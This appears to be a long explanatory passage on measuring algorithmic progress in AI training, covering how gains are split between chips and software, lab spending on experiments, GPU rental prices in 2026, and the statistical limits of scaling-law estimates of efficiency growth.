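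The 44-fold reduction in FLOP combines better training methods with better text. Dwarkesh Patel and his co-author directly compared recipes and datasets from 2019 and 2025, and found that together they gave a gain of only about 15× at a similar level of compute. The difference may be due to GPT-2's many repeated passes over its training text, which used compute without adding new text, or Epoch's estimate may be too high.

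A second comparison keeps the chip the same. Karpathy had already reproduced GPT-2 in July 2024, also on eight H100s, in 24 hours and for $672, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Tesla AI Director reproduces GPT-2 in 24 hours for only $672*. He trained on about 33.6 billion tokens using 3.1 × 10^20 FLOP, which implies a utilisation of about 46%. By January 2026 the time had fallen by a factor of 7.9, with fewer FLOP contributing a factor of 7.2 and higher utilisation a factor of 1.1. Almost none of the saving came from new chips, though these factors are approximate because the two runs used different tests for matching GPT-2.

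Later updates to *nanochat* show some of the contributions separately. On its GitHub leaderboard, switching to 8-bit numbers cut training time from 3.04 hours to 2.91, and doubling the number of tokens per training step cut it to 2.76. In March 2026, a new dataset from Nvidia cut it to 2.02 hours, a 1.37× speedup, larger than that from the other two changes combined. Training then cost about $48.

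The dataset can be classed as algorithmic progress under the usual convention, because it would also help on other chips. The other two updates are harder to classify. The 8-bit method needs an H100 or newer GPU. The gain from changing the number of tokens per step depends on scale, because Karpathy had tuned the old number for a model with 12 layers and the GPT-2 replacement had 26.

When a gain requires both a new chip and new software, the credit each gets depends on which is counted first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new chip makes training 5 times cheaper with the old software, and that new software makes it 2 times cheaper on the old chip. Together they make it 20 times cheaper, because the software includes an 8-bit method that only the new chip can use. If the chip is counted first, it gets credit for 5× and the software for 4×. If the software is counted first, it gets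 credit for 2× and the chip for 10×. On a logarithmic scale, the chip's share of the total gain is 54% in the first case and 77% in the second, and no measurement could show that either is correct.

Holding the chip constant removes this ambiguity from measurements of past progress, but not from forecasts. In a related contest, programmers compete to train a smaller GPT-2 model on eight H100s. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that the time fell from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, a factor of 19. Some of the changes, such as a new optimizer, should work on any chip, but others, such as a custom 8-bit final layer, rely on what the H100 can do. Forecasters who multiply the full 19× by the next chip's speedup would be assuming that all of the changes carry over to it.

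## How spending changes hardware prices and algorithmic research

When AI developers raise their budgets, they buy more computation, do more research and compete harder for chips. Growth in spending (S) therefore probably speeds up algorithmic progress (A). It also lowers the computation each dollar buys (H) while chips are scarce, but may raise H years later by funding better chips. Better algorithms also affect how much developers want to spend.

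### Experiments as an input to research

Researchers can rarely work out on paper whether an idea will make training more efficient, so they train models with and without it and compare the results. Experiment compute is the computation they use for these tests, as opposed to the computation that trains the final model.

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much of it past inventions had used. Barnett listed 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 built into those models or their predecessors. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the FLOP for every model trained in it, and recorded the combined peak speed of the chips, called hardware capacity. Some examples:

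| Innovation | FLOP used in experiments | Hardware capacity (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer (2017) | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to rescale a network's internal numbers (2019) | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| ZeRO, a method for spreading training over many chips (2020) | Negligible | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention (2022) | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |

Hardware capacity grew by a factor of 2.14 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.44 to 2.76. Among innovations that used a significant number of FLOP, the number of FLOP used grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, and researchers with more hardware tended to use more FLOP. Chip speed per dollar grew by a factor of about 1.3 a year, so falling prices explain only part of the growth in capacity. The remaining factor of about 1.65 a year came from access to more expensive equipment.

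However, nine of the 36 innovations used almost no FLOP. Several of these rearrange a calculation without changing its result, so a short test is enough to check them. ZeRO was one of the nine, but its developers still needed a large cluster to test it. About half of the 36 would have been possible with eight H100s, or with no more FLOP than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. Barnett concludes that compute limits alone would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

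These figures measure the compute that researchers used, which may be more than they needed. A team with a bigger cluster may run bigger experiments just because it can. But the count leaves out failed ideas, unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI, and later tests of whether an idea still works at scale. Barnett also counts every innovation equally, although Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the efficiency gain up to 2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The Transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips, while the Chinchilla correction took many expensive training runs. The list of 36 innovations is therefore weak evidence of how much of the total gain depended on large experiments.

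### How much laboratories spend on experiments

Developers spend far more on experiments and other research than on their final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the three companies with usable figures:

| Company | Compute spending on research and development | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
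| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, training data generation, and models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what works. MiniMax fits that pattern, but Z.ai does not. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a rough estimate for one family of video models, without which MiniMax's share falls to about 12%.

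The OpenAI figure depends on an accounting assumption. The company's documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, the share for final runs would be 12%. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle more than final runs do, so their share of FLOP is smaller than their share of dollars.

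More recent data don't separate experiments from final training runs. Anthropic's IPO filing shows $8.95 billion of compute and infrastructure costs in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware) estimates that at least 66% of this went to training, research and internal use.

To estimate how strongly experiment compute affects algorithms, one can use a method from Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They combine staff, experiment compute and the compute for AI systems that do research work into a single quantity called research effort. If a developer divides its budget efficiently, a 1% increase in one input raises research effort by that input's share of the budget, in per cent. So

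g_R = s_staff × g_staff + s_exp × g_exp + s_AI × g_AI

where each s is a share of research spending and each g is a growth rate in logarithms.

OpenAI spent $7.81 billion on research and development in 2024 and $19.18 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot. The 2024 figure and the estimate above suggest that about $4.5 billion, or 58% of that year's spending, went to compute outside the final runs. If all of that counts as experiment compute, increasing it by 10% would raise research effort by almost 6%. This holds only for modest changes, because the shares of spending may change.

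Cunningham and colleagues then divide the growth rate of A by the growth rate of research effort. They take both to be about threefold a year, so the ratio is 1, and faster growth in effort would eventually bring equally faster growth in A. They thereby attribute all the measured progress to research effort, including gains that came from using existing algorithms at larger scale. They cite Gundlach and colleagues' finding that small-scale progress was 1.5 times a year. That rate would lower the ratio to about 0.37, so spending would have a much weaker effect on new ideas.

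### Whether researchers can replace experiment compute

If experiment compute became scarce, researchers might manage with fewer experiments by choosing and designing them better. Economists measure this possibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Two inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A standard formula for research effort F is

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

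where K is experiment compute, L is researchers' labour and γ sets the weight of compute. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

Suppose the weights are equal, compute (K) and labour (L) both start at 1, and labour then rises tenfold while compute stays the same. Research effort rises to 4.3 if σ is 2, to 3.2 if σ is 1, and to 1.8 if σ is 0.5. In the last case it can never exceed 2, however many researchers there are, because the fixed amount of compute limits how much research they can do.

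In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They estimated each company's staff, wages, compute and compute prices for each year, which gave 27 observations. If wages rise by 10% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimises its costs should raise its compute per researcher by roughly σ × 10%, so the slope of that relationship gives σ.

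Their baseline estimate is 2.58, which makes compute and researchers strong substitutes. Their second version assumes that useful experiments have to be close in size to the largest models. The input is then the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. This gives an estimate of −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

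Over the period, the companies devoted a growing share of their research spending to compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, so in the baseline version the companies appear to have switched to the cheaper input, which suggests that compute and researchers are substitutes. The other version uses the cost of a near-frontier experiment, which rose faster than wages because training runs grew so quickly. In that version, the companies spent a growing share on the input that was becoming more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without it.

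Neither estimate is reliable, mainly because companies do not publish their research compute. Whitfill and Wu assume it was one-third of training compute for every company in every year. Epoch AI's later estimate for OpenAI implies that spending outside the final training runs was about nine times spending on them. If the true ratio were constant, an error in it would not change σ, because it would affect only the regression's constant term, but a ratio that changed over time would bias both estimates.

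The second version also fixes research compute at one-third of training compute. This fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, so the input whose effect Whitfill and Wu want to measure does not vary in the data. Training compute is also on both sides of the regression, which helps explain why the regression fits 98% of the variation.

The baseline is fragile too. Calculating compute prices differently lowers its estimate from 2.58, which implies substitutes, to 0.89, which implies complements. Whitfill and Wu also note that if the baseline were correct, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

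If a company doubles its spending on both experiments and final runs at constant prices, the two versions predict different results. In the baseline, its experiment compute doubles and research speeds up. In the second version, each experiment also becomes twice as large, so the company can run no more of them than before. Which version is more accurate depends on how well small experiments predict large runs. The gains from mixture-of-experts, optimizers and data filters all change with scale, which suggests that at least some research needs large experiments. More spending therefore probably speeds up algorithmic progress, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

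### How better algorithms affect spending

An essay in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter argues that efficiency gains are more likely to increase spending than reduce it, for two reasons. A better algorithm makes a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a more capable model. It also makes AI services cheaper, so customers use them in place of other things, such as human labour. In January 2025, many commentators predicted instead that DeepSeek's efficient training methods would reduce demand for chips.

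A simple demand curve shows when the second effect increases spending. Suppose each 1% fall in the price of effective compute, 1/(H × A), raises the quantity customers want by η%. Total spending is price times quantity, so

S ∝ (H × A)^(η − 1)

If efficiency (A) doubles and η is 1.5, spending rises by 41%, so effective compute rises 2.8-fold instead of doubling. If η is 0.5, spending falls by 29%, so effective compute rises only 1.4-fold. Spending is independent of efficiency only if η is 1.

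The essay's main evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. Efficiency gains therefore did not stop spending from growing, but spending might have risen even faster without them. Investors may also have responded to new capabilities that came mostly from larger training runs. The essay's argument about returns is stronger than its argument from this spending trend, especially for improvements such as the Transformer that are worth more at large scale. Distillation, by contrast, adds little to the value of larger runs.

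The history of ordinary computers shows how the effect can reverse. The price of computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. US spending on computing grew from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of the economy in 2000, then shrank as a share of the economy even though prices kept falling. The essay suggests that the market had become saturated, as the mobile phone market did because few people want a second phone. The same could happen with AI if it stopped gaining new abilities and everyone who wanted a chatbot already had one. Cutting the cost of each answer would then mainly reduce the number of chips companies need.

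Anthropic's recent accounts show no such saturation. In the second quarter of 2026, its revenue was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while its compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The company told investors that demand consistently exceeded its computing capacity. Its minimum purchase commitments, most of them for compute, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Its models both improved and became cheaper to run over the same period, so these figures cannot show how much of the demand came from efficiency.

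Growing revenue lets AI companies buy more compute for training and experiments, which helps them develop better models and in turn raises revenue. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in their model but do not estimate its strength. They note that outside investment pays for much of the companies' spending. Budgets therefore also depend on what investors expect, and a new model that disappoints investors could reduce budgets even if its algorithms were more efficient than those of the previous model.

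### What demand does to chip prices

Over several years, higher demand should improve chips. Past studies cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that semiconductors, like many other technologies, need more and more research to keep improving at a steady rate, and chip buyers pay for that research. Anthropic's contracts include about $161 billion to lease Google-designed chips from Broadcom and an AMD deal that could exceed $20 billion. Orders of this size give several competing chip makers a reason to invest. The size of the benefit is uncertain, and Epoch's GATE model assumes it is small.

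In the short run, higher demand makes compute more expensive because supply cannot grow fast enough. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, names advanced chips, memory and electricity as the main constraints in *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*.

Rental prices for AI chips rose sharply in 2026. Tunguz, an investor, reports that renting a B200 cost $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 six weeks later, according to Ornn, a trading platform for AI compute. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), a South Korean news report, puts Ornn's prices on 7 September at $6.75 an hour for a B200 and $3.28 for an H100. The H100 price had risen by 22% in a month, reportedly because companies that could not get newer chips turned to older ones.

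GPU rentals have no single market price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes an index based on surveys of cloud companies and their customers, while other indexes use completed deals or advertised rates. In mid-October, one index of completed deals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, but the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Reports of how much rental prices have risen since January also differ, even when they use the same Ornn data. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, a version with more memory, while the Russian report *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% and 143%. The Russian report adds that most prices fell in the first quarter before they rose, and that the data do not show why they rose.

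One can convert these rents into price-performance by dividing a chip's peak 16-bit output per hour by its hourly price:

| Date | Chip | Price per hour | Peak 16-bit FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | H100 | about $2 | 1.8 × 10^18 |
| Early March 2026 | B200 | $2.31 | 3.5 × 10^18 |
| Mid-April 2026 | B200 | $4.95 | 1.6 × 10^18 |
| 7 September 2026 | B200 | $6.75 | 1.2 × 10^18 |
| 7 September 2026 | H100 | $3.28 | 1.1 × 10^18 |
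| Mid-October 2026 | H100 | $2.74 | 1.3 × 10^18 |

In early March 2026, a dollar spent on a B200 bought about twice as much peak computation as a dollar spent on an H100 in 2024, roughly in line with the long-run trend of 1.5 times a year. The 2024 H100 price is the typical rate that Epoch AI uses in its estimates. By September, a dollar spent on a B200 bought a third less computation than a dollar spent on an H100 had bought in 2024, although the B200 is more than twice as fast. Developers who can train with 4-bit numbers get more from the B200 than these figures show.

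The March price was unusually low, and these are mostly short-term rents, which vary more than long-contract prices. Even so, rents changed more within six months than they would from two years of normal hardware progress. Estimates of H based on rents would therefore have been very different in March 2026 and in September.

Tunguz observes that every major model release since September 2025 preceded or coincided with a jump in the price of the B200. Releases are so frequent that some would coincide with price jumps by chance, but a causal link is plausible because a better model attracts customers, and serving them requires chips.

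### Whether an H100 is worth more than three years ago

Dylan Patel claimed in 2026 that an H100 was worth more than it had been three years earlier. He argues that if Nvidia could make unlimited numbers of its newest chips, the H100's rent would have fallen from about $2 an hour in 2024 to $1 in 2026, because each new generation does more work per dollar. But new chips are scarce, so the rent depends on what a customer can earn with an H100. Better algorithms have raised the old chip's value, because an H100 running GPT-5.4 produces more text, and more valuable text, than one running GPT-4.

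The rental data partly support this. The October 2026 price of $2.74 is 37% above the typical rate for 2024, although prices would normally have fallen over that time. Patel also reports that some AI laboratories signed two- or three-year contracts at up to $2.40 an hour for a chip that costs about $1.40 an hour to own and run. IntuitionLabs found that the cloud company Lambda raised its advertised price from $2.99 an hour in 2025 to $3.99 in October 2026.

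However, the rise since 2024 does not prove a rise since 2023. Epoch AI also allowed for a range of $1.50 to $3 in 2024, which includes the price of completed deals in October 2026. A chip's value depends on its remaining life as well as its rent. If a chip lasts five years, a new one rented at $2 an hour earns more over its life than a two-year-old one does in its remaining three years at $2.40. The evidence supports the claim that an hour of H100 time was worth more in 2026 than in 2024, but not that the chip itself was worth more than in 2023.

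If Patel is right about the cause, A directly affects H. When chips are scarce, better algorithms raise the rent on them, so part of the gain goes to the chips' owners. If rents rise in response, a developer whose software becomes twice as efficient gets less than twice as much effective compute per dollar.

### Why twice the money buys less than twice the compute

Suppose that AI companies together rent a million hours of chip time a day at $2 an hour, then double their daily spending from $2 million to $4 million. Cloud companies can supply only 25% more chip time at short notice, so the AI companies bid against one another until the price reaches $3.20 an hour. Doubling their spending has therefore bought them only 25% more compute, or 1.25 million hours a day, and computation per dollar has fallen by 37.5%.

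More generally, if each 1% increase in price brings ε% more supply, then

compute ∝ S^(ε/(1 + ε))

With ε at 1, doubling spending buys 1.41 times as much compute, and with ε at 3 it buys 1.68 times as much. If supply cannot grow, the price doubles and the amount of compute stays the same. A forecaster who multiplies S by an unchanged H assumes that supply is unlimited at the current price.

That assumption is reasonable for a small developer, whose orders don't move the market, but much less so for the largest companies or for a forecast in which the whole industry expands at once. It becomes more accurate over longer periods, as new factories open and ε rises.

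Long contracts delay the effect of higher rents. Most of OpenAI's compute comes from five-year deals, according to Patel, so a jump in rents does not immediately change what it pays for the chips it already uses. But it has to pay current prices for any extra compute at short notice. Anthropic warns in its filing that compute bought at short notice usually costs more per unit.

The timing of payments can also distort H. Patel estimates that Google's capital spending of about $180 billion in 2026 includes construction for 2027 and deposits on power turbines for 2028 and 2029. Dividing the compute that comes online in 2026 by that year's spending would make computation look more expensive than it is, and the same calculation for 2028 could make it look too cheap.

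## Why historical data cannot cleanly divide the credit

Growing budgets have paid for both larger training runs and more research, so compute and algorithms have improved together. To estimate the efficiency multiplier A from past models, researchers have to separate these two trends, which have rarely diverged. The two main methods are to track the compute needed to reach a fixed score and to fit an equation to many models of different sizes and dates. Both usually show rapid progress, but neither can show whether developers kept inventing better algorithms or mainly gained more from a few algorithms by training at larger scale.

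### The compute needed for a fixed score

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, ran the AlexNet experiment that Cotra relied on. The fixed score was AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet's five best guesses included the correct label 79.1% of the time. The most efficient design of 2019 matched that score with 22 times fewer passes through the photographs and half as much computation per pass, which together give the 44-fold saving.

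A 44-fold efficiency gain over seven years is about 1.7× a year. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the trends in compute and efficiency, as later forecasters did. They estimated that effective compute for the largest experiments grew 7.5-million-fold between 2012 and 2018, 300,000-fold from compute times 25-fold from efficiency.

This method needs no scaling law, because every model in the comparison reached the score. The result still depends on details of training. Hernandez and Brown made the learning rate fall more smoothly, which alone often raised the measured efficiency of newer models by a factor of 2 to 4. AlexNet came within half a per cent of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data. If its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30× instead of 44×.

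The choice of score matters much more. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated how fast the required compute fell for several levels of accuracy on ImageNet, this time counting only a model's first guess:

| Accuracy to reach | Time for required compute to halve | Equivalent gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
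| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The estimate that image recognition became 250,000 times more efficient in a year is implausible. It arises because older designs need enormous amounts of compute to reach a score of 88%, if they can reach it at all, so the first few models to get there seem to improve almost without limit. A low target score makes new algorithms look less valuable, because older designs can reach it with a modest increase in compute.

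Language models have the same problem on a smaller scale. In an appendix to their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match the performance of three models. It halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher.

### A scaling law with a time trend

To avoid choosing a single score, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, fitted one equation to about 230 language models published between 2012 and 2023. They started from the Chinchilla scaling law and let its two error terms shrink over time:

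L = L₀ + (a₁/N^α) × e^(−r₁t) + (a₂/D^β) × e^(−r₂t)

L is the model's loss on a standard test text, t is the number of years since a reference date, and L₀, N and D are again the irreducible loss, the parameters and the training tokens. The constants a₁ and a₂ set the size of the two errors, and the exponents α and β set how fast more parameters and more data reduce them. r₁ and r₂ are the yearly rates at which the errors shrink when N and D stay the same, which Ho and colleagues attribute to better algorithms.

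The equation can express a year of progress as extra resources. Multiplying the first error term by e^(−r₁) has the same effect as multiplying the number of parameters by e^(r₁/α), and the second term works the same way for data. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at a yearly rate, in logarithms, of

r₁/α + r₂/β

With the fitted values, this is 0.004/0.068 + 0.036/0.040, or about 0.96, which corresponds to a gain of 2.6× a year. Repeating the fit on resampled data gave a median halving time of 8.4 months, or 2.7× a year. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3× to 1.8× a year.

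The headline figure of a 22,000-fold gain comes from extending such rates over many years. Ho and colleagues give it for 2014 to 2023, although later discussions often apply it to 2012 to 2023. It works out to 3.0× a year over nine years, or 2.5× over eleven. A halving time of 8.4 months would give only about 7,400-fold in nine years, so the larger figure also relies on faster rates from other versions of the equation. The ends of the confidence interval for the halving time would give about 190-fold and 17-million-fold. Ho and colleagues point out that no pair of models in their data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold.

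The data also reveal little about what kind of progress occurred. The confidence intervals for r₁ and r₂ both include zero, so the gains could have come mostly from better use of parameters or mostly from better use of data. Only the estimate of total progress is reasonably stable. The equation cannot separate better text from better methods of learning from it either, which matters if, as Patel's experiments suggest, data contributed more than model design.

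A more serious limitation for forecasting is that the equation has fixed exponents. When Ho and colleagues added a term for the Transformer, the fixed exponents meant that it had to lower the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale. They found a compute-equivalent gain of 6.6× at 10^22 FLOP and 7.2× at 10^25 FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves that allow different exponents to data from small experiments, and these curves imply a gain in the hundreds or thousands at around 10^22 FLOP. The larger estimate is doubtful because it relies on extrapolation, but fixed exponents would have ruled it out even if it were correct.

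Ho and colleagues also tried versions with other kinds of exponents, including some that change over time. On models left out of the fit, their main version explained about 91% of the variation, and the alternatives explained 88% to 91%. So the historical data fit an account of steady multiplication about as well as one in which newer algorithms scale better.

### Two histories with the same data

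A small invented example shows why the two stories are so hard to tell apart. Suppose that the largest training run uses four times as much compute each year, and that analysts observe the following losses:

| Year | Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^18 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^19 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^19 | 1.38 |
| 4 | 2.6 × 10^20 | 1.21 |

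In the first history, the scaling exponent is 0.06 and researchers double the efficiency of their algorithms every year. Effective compute grows eightfold a year, and the loss falls by a factor of 8^0.06, or 1.13. In the second history, developers adopted a design with an exponent of 0.09 before year 0 and have invented nothing since. Compute grows fourfold a year, and the loss falls by a factor of 4^0.09, which is also 1.13, so the two histories produce identical tables.

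An analyst who assumes an exponent of 0.06 will report that efficiency doubled every year. If the second history is the true one, that number measures a growing advantage over an older design, not the pace of invention. There are many other possibilities. The table requires only that

α × (2 + x) = 0.18

where 2 is the number of times compute doubles each year and x is the number of times efficiency doubles. An exponent of 0.045 gives x = 2, or a fourfold gain in efficiency every year. The estimated rate of progress therefore depends almost entirely on the exponent.

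Finding out which history is true would require a model that is not on the trend. A model trained in year 4 with the latest methods but only 10^18 FLOP would have a reducible loss of 1.69 under the first history and 2.00 under the second. Real datasets contain small models from recent years, which allows Ho and colleagues to estimate separate effects of compute and time. But they warn that scaling and new algorithms are hard to disentangle because they usually arrived together. The small models also tend to come from different laboratories than the large ones, and those laboratories may not use equally good methods.

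### Selection bias

The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted assumes that every laboratory has equally good algorithms at a given date, but some are ahead of others. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) examines what happens if laboratories know how good their algorithms are and take this into account when deciding how large a model to train.

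Whitfill simplifies the problem by looking only at the amount of data and ignoring the irreducible loss. Taking logarithms then gives

ln L = constant − β × ln D − r₂ × t − β × ε

where ε is the amount by which a laboratory's algorithms are better than the average for that date. The analyst cannot observe ε and leaves it out.

Suppose laboratories with better algorithms choose larger runs. Their models have low losses partly because of more data (D) and partly because of the better algorithms (ε), but fitting the equation attributes the whole reduction to D. The estimate of β is then too high. The estimated time trend, r₂, is too low, because data also grew over time and accounts for too much of the improvement. The rate of algorithmic progress is r₂/β, so both errors make its estimate too low. If laboratories with better algorithms choose smaller runs instead, both errors reverse and the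 estimate is too high.

Whitfill's results can be written as a short formula. Let g be the true rate of progress and m the yearly growth of training data, both in logarithms. Let s be the covariance between ln D and ε, divided by the variance of ln D around its own time trend. In a large sample,

estimated rate = (g − m × s)/(1 + s)

as long as s is greater than −1. With g = 0.45 and m = 0.5, for instance, the estimate is 0.29 if s is 0.2 and 0.69 if s is −0.2.

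Whitfill also ran simulations with the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, assuming true progress of 45% a year. The estimate fell to 16.5% with a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality, and rose to 93% with a correlation of −0.5. The size of the error depends on how much laboratories differ, which Whitfill had to guess.

It is unclear whether the published estimates are too low or too high. A company with good engineers may have both better algorithms and more data, which would make the estimates too low. But a company already ahead may not need a very large run to release the best model, while a competitor with worse algorithms has to make up the difference with compute, which would make the estimates too high.

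The main evidence suggests that Ho and colleagues overestimated the rate of progress. Controlled experiments, which keep the algorithm fixed, give a β of about 0.37, whereas their study found about 0.04. If the time trend were right and only β were wrong, the study would have overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. In Epoch AI's newsletter, one of the researchers behind the 2024 estimate calls this potentially a "devastating rebuttal".

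However, selection is unlikely to explain the whole gap. To lower β from 0.37 to 0.04, s would have to be about −0.89. By the same formulas, if training data grew by more than about 12% a year, the true r₂ would then be negative, meaning algorithms had got worse. Datasets for leading models grew much faster than that. Other differences between the studies must therefore contribute. Whitfill calls the ninefold figure only a first pass, and Ho and colleagues suggest that most of their models fall in a range of compute where steep and shallow scaling laws are hard to tell apart.

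### Measuring the slope first

If the exponent is the problem, one solution is to estimate it separately, using models that share the same algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, with 179 models and 38 benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so the researchers first combined all 38 into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Models tested on several benchmarks connect the old tests to the new ones.

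They then related capability to training compute:

M = k × ln F + q

M is the model's capability, F is its training compute, k is how much capability rises with compute, and q is the quality of its training recipe. Algorithmic progress raises q. Models in the same family share a recipe, so q is constant and any difference in capability should come from compute. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168, which means a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 to M. For comparison, the gap in M between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is 0.56.

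With k fixed, one can calculate q for every other model. Among the most capable models, q rose by 0.297 a year. A developer who kept the old recipe would have needed about 6 times as much compute each year (e^(0.297/0.168)) to get the same improvement. Among the models with the best recipes for their date, the equivalent increase in compute was about 9 times a year.

This improves on fitting everything at once, because the choice of k no longer depends on a trend in which compute and algorithms rose together. But it relies heavily on 12 models. The separate LLaMA generations gave k values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, which imply progress of about 5×, 4× and 20× a year. Statistical error widens the range to between 1× and 50×.

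The method also applies one k to every recipe, which assumes that their lines are parallel. In the Rosetta Stone study, Ho and colleagues acknowledge that k could change, so that compute requirements might fall faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. They write that they do not have enough data to test this, so they assume k is constant. If LLaMA 3.1 really had a slope of 0.12 and LLaMA 2 one of 0.20, the newer recipe's advantage would shrink by a factor of about 4.6 with every tenfold increase in compute. Ho and colleagues suspect an error in the 0.12 estimate but have not found one.

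### The range of published rates

Estimates of algorithmic progress rose in 2025, mostly because researchers began to include newer models and post-training. Some of the highest came in December from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI. The post returned to the fixed-score method. It took several score levels on a combined index of ten benchmarks, listed the models that reached each level with less training compute than any before them, and measured how fast the compute needed fell between 2023 and 2025. The median across the levels was a 16× fall per year, and a weighted average was about 60×.

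The results for individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000× a year. At the level with the highest rate, the first model was xAI's Grok 3, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed about a week later with far less estimated compute. Grok 3 had probably used more compute than it needed, since researchers did not make an order of magnitude of progress in that week. Rohin Shah, a co-author of the Rosetta Stone study, objected that two such inefficient models were driving the results. Removing them lowered the weighted average only to 44× and left the median at 16×, and he withdrew the claim. He still considered the method unreliable, because choices that should hardly matter changed the answer so much. Despite this disagreement, the two sides expected similar progress over the following year, about 20-fold and 13-fold.

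The post distinguishes catching up from progress at the frontier, and its numbers measure only catching up. A company that is catching up can save compute by training on text from the model it is trying to match, but this doesn't help the leading company as much. Forecasting the most capable models requires the rate of progress at the frontier. The post acknowledges that this rate is hard to measure because it depends on how well old algorithms would have performed with amounts of compute they were never run with.

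Epoch AI's post collects these and other estimates, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker. Some of the ranges are statistical intervals, while others are personal judgements or spreads between model families.

| Estimate | Central rate per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5× to 64× |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3× | 2× to 40× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, slope from LLaMA models | 6× | 2× to 50× |
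| The same study, compute for a fixed capability | 10× | 2× to 400× |
| The same study, ordinary regression | 20× | 7× to 40× |
| MIRI, 2025, overall judgement | 20× | 2× to 200× |
| Author of the Epoch AI post, overall judgement | 10× | 2× to 50× |

The range for the 2024 study is wider than in the original paper because it uses updated data.

All of these estimates suggest that the compute needed for a given result falls quickly, and it would be surprising if they were all wrong about that. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they could all be biased in the same way. They draw on overlapping sets of models from a period when compute grew rapidly, and the statistical estimates assume that gains do not depend on scale.

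The Epoch AI post compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. Progress of 10× a year would make the newer model's methods about a million times as efficient, but the two designs do not seem different enough to explain a gain that large. The post suggests that better data and a few inventions whose benefits depend on scale account for much of the gap, though it doubts that they explain all of it.

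### Shares of the credit

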